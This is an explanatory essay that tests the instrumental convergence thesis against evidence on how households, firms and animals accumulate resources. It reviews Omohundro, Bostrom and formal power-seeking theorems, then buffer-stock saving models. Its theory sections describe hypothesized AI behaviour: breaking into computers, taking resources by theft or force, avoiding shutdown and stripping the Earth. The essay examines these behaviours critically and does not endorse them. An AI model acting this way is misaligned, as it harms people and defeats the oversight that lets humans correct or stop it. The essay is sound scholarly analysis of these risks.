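# Do real agents accumulate resources the way instrumental convergence predicts?

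## The instrumental convergence thesis and what it predicts about resources

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because a few things help with almost any aim. Resources such as money, energy, land and computing power are the standard example. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, whether a person, a company, an animal or a machine. The idea comes from writing about advanced AI, where it underlies the worry that a machine with a harmless-looking goal might still try to take what people own. The same reasoning applies to other agents, and economists and biologists have spent decades measuring how much households, companies, states and animals store, which allows a fairly direct check of the prediction.

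The thesis rests on a distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Suppose a woman's final goal is to spend more time with a grandchild who lives abroad. Buying a plane ticket is an instrumental goal, and so is earning the money for it. Her neighbor wants to learn the cello, and he needs money too, for an instrument and lessons. Their final goals have nothing in common, but a pay raise would help them both. According to the thesis, agents with a very wide range of final goals share instrumental goals in this way, and this shapes what they do.

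### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument first. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in a conference volume in February 2008) lists several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. His running example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot needs computers to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both, if necessary by breaking into other machines. In the talk that presented the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and that the agent has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting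 them.

Omohundro later argued, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), that agents will want resources sooner as well as in larger amounts, because they can use early gains for longer and keep rivals from claiming the resources first. He also wrote that when others already hold the resources, an agent will have a motive to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder."

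The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and stated it more carefully. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: acquiring resources, self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, getting smarter and improving one's technology. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people, for example, have no urge to file a tax return, but they file one because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

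The instrumental convergence thesis claims that resources are useful for many goals and that agents will therefore pursue them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, includes both claims when defining a convergent goal: many kinds of agents will find power conducive to their goals "and hence" will pursue it. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the second, since an agent may see a reason to pursue power and not act on it. Data on bank balances and body fat bear mostly on the second claim. Attempts to formalize the thesis mathematically have had a mixed reception. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concluded that the convergence claim has an element of truth but might be of limited use for prediction.

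### Bostrom on human behavior, and his conditions

Bostrom appeals to human behavior, writing that people try to get enough resources to meet their biological needs and then usually keep going far past that point. Some of the excess buys comfort and convenience. He thinks a great deal of it serves social ends, because wealth brings status, mates, friends and influence. Some people, perhaps fewer, want extra resources for altruistic projects or expensive private ones. He cites no figures for these claims.

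Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with nobody to impress would still have reason to keep acquiring resources, even if people pile up wealth largely to impress and influence each other. With mature technology, it could turn raw matter and energy to almost any purpose and acquire more resources with far less effort. Launching one self-copying space probe could start the settlement of a large part of the observable universe. More resources would then be worth acquiring even for a slight benefit, such as a few more computers to refine the agent's plans or another layer of defenses around the place it cares about.

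A footnote gives the extreme case of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last but always adds some, so the agent keeps checking and acquiring resources to do so, provided that it has nothing better to do and that acquiring them has no relevant downside.

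The argument depends mainly on the proviso. The gain from the *n*th check, *b*ₙ, shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. If the cost of a check, *c*, is zero, the agent never stops. If *c* is any fixed positive amount, however small, *b*ₙ eventually falls below *c*, and a sensible agent stops there. Endless acquisition from a modest goal therefore requires that costs be zero or fall at least as fast as the benefits. Bostrom expects the cost of acquiring resources to keep falling for a superintelligence. He says less about the carrying cost, which is what an agent loses by holding a resource, through forgone returns elsewhere, theft, decay, physical danger or misuse by insiders.

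Bostrom does consider impatience, the tendency to value the present above the future. Economists measure it with a discount rate *r*, so that a benefit *V* arriving *t* years from now is worth *Ve*^(−*rt*) today. He argues that an impatient agent would still have reason to send probes in the far future, because discounting shrinks a probe's cost *C* by the same factor as its benefit. The net value today is (*V* − *C*)*e*^(−*rt*), which stays positive forever if *V* exceeds *C*. This works when cost and benefit fall close together in time. If the agent bears the cost now and benefits after a delay *d*, it must compare *C* with *Ve*^(−*rd*), and enough impatience makes the cost larger. Bostrom allows for something like this in another footnote, which lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a superintelligence might decline to invest in a technology.

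Bostrom also names circumstances in which the incentive may disappear. Agents that have no easy way to acquire resources, or lack the technology to turn them into something useful, may often find that investing in more is not worth the effort. The same may hold for an agent surrounded by others of similar power, for example if they have already claimed everything within reach. Bostrom admits that strategic reasoning among powerful rivals is poorly understood and might qualify the whole thesis. Rivalry can also strengthen the incentive, since by his own account competition for status is a large part of why people accumulate resources.

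Under these conditions, a household that stops saving does not refute Bostrom, because he was mainly describing an agent with superb technology and no equals, which nobody has observed. Omohundro's claim is more open to such counterexamples. In a January 2012 article on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, he wrote that the argument also applies to people, animals, companies and political groups, which will show these drives if they are rational and have simple goals. In his Self-Aware Systems slides, *Positive Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he added countries and extended the claim to systems that are only approximately rational. He also noted that agents can counteract the drives, though they give something up by doing so.

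### Bounded agents

Every agent studied so far is bounded, meaning that it has limited time, knowledge, computing ability and lifespan, and acts among others of similar power. The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of how limits on knowledge and computation change rational choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he objected that standard theory requires a chooser to know every option, attach a value to every outcome and then find the best. He saw no evidence that people can do this in any complex situation.

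Simon's alternative starts from an aspiration level, a line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results. Someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer above it. Simon noted that offers often arrive one at a time, so a seller who would prefer $25,000 has to take or refuse $16,000 before knowing whether a better offer is coming. Calculating the best cutoff would require the probabilities of all later offers. Real sellers start with a high cutoff and adjust it as offers come in. Simon soon named this practice of settling for what is good enough *satisficing*.

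Simon suggested that a satisficer's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. Satisficers therefore may not stop accumulating once they reach their initial aspiration level. A saver whose idea of "enough" rises with every good year could look just like a maximizer from the outside.

Bounded agents also have a reason to hold reserves. Simon proposed that an agent who cannot plan a whole sequence of decisions in advance might judge each decision by what it yields now and the position it leaves the agent in for later. He called the first consumption and the second saving or liquidity. On this view, a reserve partly substitutes for planning that the agent cannot do.

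### What counts as accumulating

Accumulation here means building up a stock of general-purpose resources beyond what the agent needs for current use. A stock is an amount at a moment, like the balance in an account or the fat on a bird. A flow is an amount per unit of time, like a salary or a day's feeding. Either can be large without the other. For example, a surgeon who earns a fortune and spends all of it has a large flow and no stock. Omohundro's argument covers both, since renting computers would serve the chess robot as well as owning them, but we cannot tell from income data alone whether an agent stores anything.

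Idle reserves also differ from productive capital. A second oven may help a bakery sell more bread, but it is useful for little besides baking, while cash could go toward flour, rent, a lawsuit or a new line of business. A company builds a factory to pursue its particular goal, and anyone who knew that goal could have predicted the factory. The thesis makes a more distinctive prediction about general-purpose resources that the agent is not yet using. The distinction is not always clear, since farmland is both productive and easy to sell, and a state may want territory for its mines, as a buffer against invasion or for reasons of national feeling.

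### Four predictions

The broad claim still has defenders. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of AI, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei considered the argument that AI will inevitably seek power a vague story about incentives that hides many assumptions. A reader replied in an online discussion that instrumental convergence already gives precise and useful models of much of economics, markets and biology, and that people who build AI underrate how well supported it is outside their own field. Another participant asked what the evidence was, and a third objected that many highly capable people are not motivated mainly by power. The first reader did not lay out the evidence, so the claim is worth testing.

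A defender of the thesis can easily fit any result to it, by saying that an agent that hoards is following the drive and that one that gives everything away has some other value counteracting it. Testing the thesis therefore requires saying beforehand what would count against it. The thesis implies four predictions about resources, and some could hold while others fail.

*Surplus* is the prediction that agents hold more than they currently need. If most agents that could easily store something kept almost nothing, that would count against it. This is the easiest of the four predictions to satisfy, because any agent facing an uncertain future has a reason to keep a reserve in case things go badly. People storing supplies for winter would confirm it, for example, but we would learn little about convergence from that.

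*Goal-independence* is the claim that agents accumulate resources whatever their final goals. Evidence against it would be a pair of agents in similar circumstances, with similar risks and storage costs, whose holdings differ sharply because their goals differ. A whole class of capable agents that avoided reserves because of its goals would be stronger evidence. Small differences wouldn't matter much, since nobody claims that every goal calls for the same amount.

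The *no stopping point* prediction is that agents keep accumulating resources as long as more are available. Evidence against it would be a target stock, meaning a level below which the agent builds up its reserves and above which it spends them down, even though it could still get more on the same terms. The reason an agent stops also matters. If it stops because resources have become hard to store, it contradicts only the unconditional version of the prediction, because Bostrom's conditions for endless accumulation no longer hold. If it stops while more resources are still easy to get and keep, that is also evidence against the conditional version.

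Lastly, *taking from others* means that agents accumulate resources at others' expense when doing so is profitable. Omohundro lists trade as a method of acquiring resources, but it doesn't count here because a voluntary exchange normally leaves both sides better off. A strong agent that repeatedly left a weak neighbor's resources alone, although seizing them would bring a clear profit, would count against the prediction. Profitability has to be measured independently of what the agent does, or the prediction becomes true by definition. Laws also make the prediction harder to test. Omohundro credits laws and their enforcement with usually keeping human sociopaths from doing harm, and where punishment makes theft unprofitable, we can't infer from an agent's honesty what it would do without the threat of punishment.

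### The selection problem

Even if all four predictions held, that would not show that convergence among different goals was the cause. Evolution and markets both favor agents that store resources, whether or not anyone reasoned from a final goal to a useful means. Birds that carried no fat into a cold night left fewer descendants. Companies that ran out of cash went bankrupt and dropped out of the databases, so a survey of existing companies overstates how much cash the average founder would have chosen to hold.

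Omohundro would probably not regard this as an objection. In the AGI-08 talk, he described competition as one of the forces that make agents more rational, since rivals exploit mistakes and so remove the agents that make them. On that view, selection is one way agents acquire their drives. But he also noted that competition creates pressure to fix only the weaknesses that some rival is exploiting now. An animal may carry no reserve against a disaster that comes once in a thousand years, but this would not show that a reserve is useless. The difficulty is greatest for anyone who wants to extend the pattern to agents that have not undergone the same selection.

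Another complication is that many real agents share goals. Evolution shapes organisms to survive and reproduce, and markets shape companies to make profits. If a thousand companies hold cash and all of them want profit, they show only that one goal leads to one means. People's goals vary more, though maybe less than it seems. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbors. He adds that survival is usually among people's final goals, whereas an artificial agent might value it only as a means. Two people who save for old age may therefore share the final goal of staying alive.

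The most informative comparisons therefore hold circumstances steady and vary the goal. A charity and a manufacturer with equally erratic incomes make a better test than two manufacturers, and a childless couple and a pair of parents of the same age and income make a better test than two random households. Varying the costs while holding the goal steady tests Bostrom's conditions in the same way. The charity and the manufacturer may still have more in common than their stated purposes suggest, because the managers of both want to keep their jobs and a large reserve helps them do so.

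## The formal arguments and the assumption that more resources never hurt

Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips keeps acquiring resources only if doing so has no relevant downside. Several researchers have since stated the argument mathematically, which shows where that condition enters and how much depends on it. One model deals with resources directly. Most of the later work is about keeping options open, which is less closely connected to stored resources.

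### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes an agent in a universe made up of separate regions. The agent has a pool of resources, which can include matter, energy, tools and know-how. At each step, it sends some of these resources to the regions and picks an action in each region. What it can do in a region depends on what it has sent there, and the action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources the agent doesn't send out stay in the pool for the next step. The agent's utility is the sum of the scores for each region's final state, and it picks the plan with the highest utility.

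The model is meant to predict what the agent will do in a region it is indifferent to, meaning one whose states all get the same score. For example, an agent might want to build houses in a town and not care what happens to the forest next door. It could take a *null action*, which produces no new resources, such as leaving the forest alone. Or it could take a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions in one region that always returns whatever the agent put in and at some point yields something new. Cutting timber with an ax that never wears out is one example. A cheap lunch that requires no resources to begin with is a *free lunch*.

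Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it. But their formal definition excludes solar panels, because it requires every step to return everything put in, and a panel takes time to generate as much energy as its construction used.

The main lemma starts from any workable plan that takes only null actions in the forest, then adds a cheap lunch there using only resources that the plan leaves idle. The builders in town still have everything they had before, so the new plan also works and the town ends up in the same state. The forest may look different, but the agent doesn't care about the forest, so the total score is the same and taking a cheap lunch never lowers utility.

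So far, the argument shows only that the agent has no reason to refuse the lunch. A further theorem shows when it has a reason to take it. Whatever the agent's goal, if timber makes possible a plan that scores higher than the best plan without it, every optimal plan takes something from the forest. The last theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the forest. Suppose the agent can score at most 10 from the town without timber and 13 with it. If the state of the forest can change the agent's total by at most 2, the agent will cut, since 13 is more than 10 plus 2. If the forest can change the total by 4, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will cut.

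### Where the premise enters

Benson-Tilsen and Soares state the key premise in passing, writing that resources can only give the agent more freedom of action, so "they are never detrimental." This is true by construction in their model. Idle resources stay in the pool without penalty, and the score depends only on the final state of the regions, so owning resources is never bad in itself. Resources also don't decay, can't be stolen and take no effort to maintain.

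The lemma fails if storing resources has even a slight downside, because an agent that takes timber it has no use for would then do slightly worse than one that leaves the forest alone. The later theorem is more robust, because the benefit of using a resource can outweigh the downside of storing it. But the agent would then take only as much as is worth storing.

A toy example in the same paper has a similar limit even with free storage. Each region contains a fixed number of bits, set to 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit to get a unit of energy and spend a unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible everywhere except in one region, to which it is indifferent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that it will burn all the bits in that region, or all but one, as long as the other regions start with at least as many 0s as one region has bits. That condition ensures the agent has enough uses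 for the energy. If there were only three 0s to flip, it would need three units and would have no reason to burn more bits.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that a powerful AI might leave people alone if stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded, but they find this implausible because each square meter of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. They also predict that the agent will trade and cooperate only as long as this brings in more than force would, which matches the prediction about taking from others. They admit that the model doesn't predict when a bounded agent would start to behave this way, and that it handles rivals only by assuming that the agent can predict the results of its actions. These limits matter a lot for households, companies and animals.

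### Keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what the best course of action looks like across many goals. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible.

In a small decision tree, an agent first chooses whether to switch itself off permanently or stay on. If it stays on, it then settles in either the library or the garden. The agent is so patient that only the place where it ends up matters, and the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Being off is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, so switching off is best in those two. In the other four, the best ending is the library or the garden, so the agent should stay on, although nobody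 gave it a wish to survive.

Because there are infinitely many reward functions, Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by comparing rearranged versions of a single one. They take any reward function, list every way of shuffling its numbers among the states, and count the versions under which each branch is better. They prove that if one branch contains a relabeled copy of everything the other offers, it is better under at least as many versions as the other, whichever reward function they start from. The theorem also requires that the agent can't get into either branch by another route. For very patient agents, they prove a similar result under looser conditions, which implies that such agents tend to avoid being shut down.

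We can't learn which goals agents actually have by counting shuffled versions of a reward function. Turner and colleagues note that some versions may be more likely to occur than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

They also define the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward that an agent could collect from there, taken over many possible goals. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state with two places to settle has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two random draws. With *k* places, the power is *k*/(*k* + 1), so nine places give 0.9 and a tenth adds less than 0.01. Each added option raises power, but by less than the one before, and the model includes no penalty for keeping options open.

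The agent in the theorem knows its goal from the start. It takes the larger branch because its favorite ending is probably there, then goes to that ending and stays. The observer is uncertain only because they don't know the agent's goal. A family with a savings account has a good reason to keep its options open, but that reason is uncertainty about its own future, which plays no part in the theorem.

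Turner and colleagues discuss stored resources only in a conjecture at the end of the paper, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers other agents, and they describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. So the theorem somewhat supports goal-independence, at least for options, but it doesn't support the prediction that agents accumulate resources without limit.

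### Agents that do not optimize

No real agent follows an optimal policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure has a setting, such as a list of how much it values each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from outcome A to a group of outcomes B if some way of swapping the entries turns every setting that chooses A into one that chooses something in B. If *n* different swaps do this, at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A.

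They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three endings: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. For every setting that favors death, swapping death with the cherry gives one setting that favors survival, and swapping it with the apple gives another. At least twice as many settings therefore favor survival as favor death. The condition also covers procedures that learn by trial and error, but it excludes a procedure that runs into the ghost whatever its setting.

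The learning algorithm's competence matters too. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a well-known older algorithm never leaves the first room, so changing its reward can't send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power.

The condition is broad enough to include a procedure that picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random. That procedure survives two times out of three, so it "tends to seek power" even though it has no goals. The result is therefore less informative about agents that work out what would help them reach their goals, because much of it depends on how many endings lie on each side of the fork.

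Turner came to doubt the original approach. A footnote in the 2022 paper already warns that a reward function needn't describe the goals of the agent trained on it, because reward shapes an AI system during training without ensuring that the system will pursue reward afterwards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this caution and notes that Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis in 2023 to goals that agents learn in training. Turner went further in an online exchange with a critic, who argued that the optimal policy for a human would be something like the best possible arrangement of neurons, with vast knowledge from birth, and that this is useless for predicting what people do. Turner at first defended optimal policies as a helpful simplification, but later added a note conceding that the critic was right and that ignoring the point had been a serious error. Turner still thinks the theorems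 are informative about goals that an agent represents internally and plans with.

The critic's point applies to house­holds as well: the best conceivable savings plan tells us little about what a family has in the bank.

### Random goals and the missing resource

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that most goals favor gathering resources. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the money less than the time it would take and might fail anyway. He also challenges the premise that having more is never worse. Choosing among more options takes longer, and people with fewer options may resent those who have more.

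Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires. Every possible outcome gets a random value, no outcome is favored in advance, and knowing the value of one doesn't help predict the value of another. Between any two courses of action, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more than two, however, Gallow finds that the agent is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires in many simple cases, and toward choices that allow more choices later.

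A waiting game illustrates the last of these. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and the agent must eventually take one, the first is its favorite only one time in ten, so it waits on the first day nine times in ten. Gallow warns that this isn't a bias toward survival. If surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice, and the safe option ends the game, the bias favors playing. He finds no general bias toward acquiring resources, and stresses that a bias may make an act only somewhat more likely than its alternatives, without making it likely overall.

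When Gallow posted a draft online, a reader objected that none of his models includes an action like gathering resources or improving technology, and sketched a world in which most random agents would take such steps early. Gallow replied that two of his biases conflict here. A step that increases the agent's power may allow more plans to follow, but their results may be harder to predict, and he had no idea which effect would be larger. The reader then compared two plans of a million steps, one that makes a million small changes to the world and one that spends the first step on better technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. A random agent might be equally likely to prefer either of these two plans, yet almost all of the best plans could still begin with the technology step.

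Equal odds between pairs of plans don't rule out convergence on a first step. In Gallow's waiting game, taking the first prize is as likely to be better than taking the seventh as it is to be worse, but the best plan still usually starts with waiting. Gallow does establish that random goals alone don't produce a drive for resources. Whether such a drive arises depends on what the resources make possible and what an agent must give up to get them.

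### When options can be ranked by power

Tarsney agrees that the earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and surroundings, and he tries to assume less. He describes a position by the set of gambles it makes available, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers every gamble that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the first position extends the range of gambles in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would accept some risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's range in this way, but admits that this involves quite a bit of idealization.

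Most real choices involve tradeoffs, and then neither position may contain the other. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof uses two offers, which are easiest to follow with ten possible outcomes:

- The agent strikes out one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random.
- The agent picks one outcome to receive a probability of 1/4, and each of the others has a probability of 1/12.

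An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. Striking out the bad outcome guarantees it a good one, while raising the odds of one good outcome to 1/4 gives it an expected value of 11/12. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It does better by raising the odds of its favorite to 1/4, since striking out another outcome raises them only to 1/9. Which offer gives more power depends on what the agent wants. Something similar applies to wealth, where a cautious household may want insurance and an ambitious founder may want a stake in one risky venture.

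Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance at near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost every goal. In a world of many competing agents, seeking power is usually risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. He expects the thesis to predict relatively little in such a world, which is where all the agents studied so far operate.

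### From useful to pursued without limit

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes three claims. Bostrom's thesis makes two of them, that resources are useful and that agents will therefore pursue them. The case for an AI catastrophe also requires a much stronger one, that agents will pursue resources to such a degree that success would permanently disempower humanity. Each claim needs its own argument, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. For the agents in this comparison, the strongest claim corresponds to accumulating resources without a stopping point and taking from others whenever the agent would gain by it.

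Thorstad also criticizes Turner and colleagues' counting method. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the other branches offer, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. A defender could reply that a clever agent would see that these states are much the same. But then the number of states on a branch is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument for avoiding shutdown relied on that number.

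Thorstad's other example is a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of shuffled value functions that favor a crime. It doesn't make him any more likely to commit one, because nothing in his upbringing or psychology shuffles his values at random.

Tarsney offers a partial answer to these objections. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, a built-in dislike of power is no more likely than a built-in taste for it, so power's general usefulness can still give us reason to expect the agent to seek it. This argument is reasonable for an unknown future machine but less helpful for people, companies and animals, since we know a fair amount about what they want.

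In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin disputes an earlier step in the argument. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals, so the argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin examines the two main kinds of account in the philosophical literature and concludes that neither supports a general reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

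### Adding a carrying cost

A simple calculation shows how much depends on free storage. Suppose that resources cost nothing to acquire and that *x* units bring an agent a benefit of *b* ln(1 + *x*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *b* reflects how much the agent's goal gains from resources. Every extra unit helps, but by less than the one before. Suppose also that each unit costs *c* to hold. The net benefit is then

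*b* ln(1 + *x*) − *cx*.

One more unit adds about *b*/(1 + *x*) to the benefit and *c* to the cost. The best stock is *x* = *b*/*c* − 1, where the two are equal. If *b* is no larger than *c*, the agent should hold nothing.

| Cost of holding a unit (*c*) | Best stock if *b* = 10 | Best stock if *b* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 199 |
| 0.01 | 999 | 1,999 |
| approaching 0 | no limit | no limit |

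With *b* = 10 and *c* = 1, an agent holding 9 units has a net benefit of about 14. Beyond roughly 36 units, it would be worse off than if it held nothing. Even the hundredth unit brings some benefit, so more resources would still be useful to the agent in the sense Bostrom and Omohundro had in mind. The agent turns that unit down because the burden of holding it outweighs the benefit.

Only some of the four predictions hold here. Both agents in the table hold a surplus even though they gain different amounts from resources, which fits goal-independence. But each has a target stock, so the prediction of no stopping point fails at any positive cost. Costs also need to be measured separately, because an agent with 19 units may have a goal that benefits more from resources than its neighbor's does, or it may have the same goal and lower storage costs.

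Whether an agent stops accumulating resources depends as much on how the benefit of each extra unit changes as on the cost of holding it. Suppose that an agent wants as many paperclips as possible and can turn every unit of resources into the same number of them. Its net benefit from *x* units is (*b* − *c*)*x*, where *b* is the benefit of each unit and *c* is the cost of holding it. If *b* is larger than *c*, the net benefit keeps growing with *x*, even when *c* is large. This agent will stop only if the cost of holding each unit rises as the stock grows. A bakery would also keep adding ovens if the hundredth earned as much as the first, but most bakeries run out of customers long before then, so extra ovens earn less.

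## Household saving against income risk

To save, households mainly have to put off spending. Someone who keeps three months' wages in the bank could have bought a better car instead, and the more impatient they are, the more that bothers them. Impatience therefore works much like the carrying cost in the calculation above, and it may stop households from saving more. Economists have calculated the point at which saving should stop and tested the prediction on American and Italian survey data.

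### Why risk makes people save

Suppose a household lives for two periods and can save or borrow without interest. It earns 100 in the first period, and its satisfaction in each period is the natural logarithm of what it spends. If it is certain to earn 100 again, it saves nothing. If it will instead earn either 50 or 150, with equal odds, it saves about 11.2, even though its average income is the same.

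The reason is what risk does to marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more dollar. With log utility, this equals 1 divided by the amount spent. If the household saves nothing, a dollar is worth 1/100 to it now. Later, a dollar will be worth 1/50 if things go badly and 1/150 if they go well, which averages 1/75. A dollar carried forward is worth a third more than a dollar spent today, so the household saves until the two values are equal. With savings of *s*, that means

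1/(100 − *s*) = ½ [1/(50 + *s*) + 1/(150 + *s*)],

and *s* comes to about 11.2.

An impatient household gives later satisfaction less weight, which shrinks the right-hand side of the equation.

| Weight on the future | Later income is surely 100 | Later income is 50 or 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | saves 0 | saves 11.2 |
| 0.8 | borrows 11.1 | saves 2.4 |
| 0.7 | borrows 17.6 | borrows 2.6 |

Income risk cuts the most impatient household's borrowing by 15, but the household still ends up in debt, so someone who saw only its bank statement might think it took no precautions.

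Income risk alone increases saving only if marginal utility is convex, meaning that it rises more when spending falls than it drops when spending rises by the same amount. A household can dislike risk without meeting this condition. If marginal utility falls in a straight line as spending rises, a bad year raises the value of a dollar by exactly as much as a good year lowers it, so risk leaves the average unchanged and the household saves nothing extra. Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, credit the convexity condition to Hayne Leland, who published it in 1968. In 1990 Miles Kimball called the property *prudence* and measured it as −*u*‴/*u*″, the third derivative of the utility function divided by the second, with the sign reversed.

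For log utility, prudence at a spending level of *c* is 2/*c*, or 0.02 when *c* is 100. Prudence times half the variance of income is roughly the certain pay cut that would raise the value of a later dollar as much as the risk does. The variance here is 2,500, so the pay cut is 25. This matches the calculation above, since a sure income of 75 also makes a dollar worth 1/75.

Prudence depends on how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a household gets richer, not on what the household buys. A would-be cellist and a grandmother saving for a plane ticket could be equally prudent. But some goals create no precautionary motive. An agent that values every paperclip equally gains as much from one more in bad times as in good, so uncertainty alone gives it no reason to keep a reserve.

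Ventura and Horioka qualify the standard account by noting that many real risks, such as losing a job, can only make a household poorer. Such risks lower expected income, so any household that dislikes risk will save in response, whether or not it is prudent. If later income in the example were 50 or 100, a household with linear marginal utility would save 12.5 and one with log utility about 15.9.

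They also show that prudence need not increase saving if households can buy financial claims that pay out only in certain circumstances. In one of their examples, a prudent household insures itself fully at a fair price and pays for the insurance out of its savings, so its savings shrink as the risk grows. The total it puts into savings and insurance stays the same however large the risk is. Reserves and insurance both protect the household against the risk here, so a household that can insure cheaply has less need to accumulate resources.

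### The tug-of-war between prudence and impatience

Most households face income risk every year and can't fully insure against it. The buffer-stock model describes how they might save in response. *A Theory of the Consumption Function, With and Without Liquidity Constraints* (Carroll 2001) presents a version in which a household's income varies from year to year and has a 0.5 percent chance of dropping to zero. The household wants to spend ahead of its future raises, but it also fears running out of money, and this fear grows as its savings shrink. Its target stock is the level of savings at which the fear balances its impatience to spend.

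The target in the model is a share of permanent income, which is what the household would earn without temporary ups and downs. Carroll simulated households that earn 4 percent interest, discount the future at about 4 percent a year and expect their income to grow by 3 percent a year. On average they hold 0.43 of a year's income, or about five months' worth. With expected growth of 2 percent they hold 0.52 of a year's income, and with no expected growth they hold 2.26 years' worth. People who expect raises want to spend some of the money now, so they save less. Savings can therefore differ fivefold between households that have the same preferences and risks but expect different income growth.

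Since the target is a ratio of savings to income, when a household stays at its target and its income grows by 3 percent a year, its savings also grow by 3 percent a year. The dollar amount keeps rising even though the household has reached its target, so a fair test of the prediction that agents never stop accumulating has to compare savings with income.

Carroll and Toche (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving*, simplify the problem by making permanent job loss the only risk. With log utility, target savings in years of income are then approximately

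1 / [(*g* − *i*) + *d*(1 + (*g* + *d* − *i*)/*p*)],

where *g* is income growth, *i* the interest rate, *d* the discount rate and *p* the yearly chance of losing the job. If income grows by 3 percent, interest and discounting are both 4 percent and the risk is 0.5 percent, the target is about 3.7 years' income. It is so high because the job never comes back. Raising the discount rate to 6 percent cuts the target to about 1.5 years' income, while doubling the risk raises it to about 6.7. Carroll and Toche suggest that the same reasoning could apply to a country that depends on a single export.

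### When there is no target

Some households are too patient to have a target. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, work out the conditions under which one exists. They start from the spending path that a household would choose if it faced no risk. Its spending would grow each year by a factor of

(*Rβ*)^(1/*γ*),

where *R* is 1 plus the interest rate, *β* is the weight on next year's satisfaction relative to this year's, and *γ* is the household's aversion to risk. The household is *growth impatient* if this factor is smaller than *G*, the factor by which its income grows. It then wants to spend some of its future income early, and this is what pulls against prudence.

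With *R* = 1.04, *β* = 0.96 and *γ* = 2, the factor is 0.999. A household whose income grows by 3 percent a year (*G* = 1.03) easily meets the condition. One with a flat income (*G* = 1) only just meets it, which is why Carroll's simulated households saved so much when they expected no growth. If *β* rises to 0.97, the factor becomes 1.004 and the household with a flat income fails the condition. However much it has saved, it prefers to save more, and its savings keep growing relative to its income.

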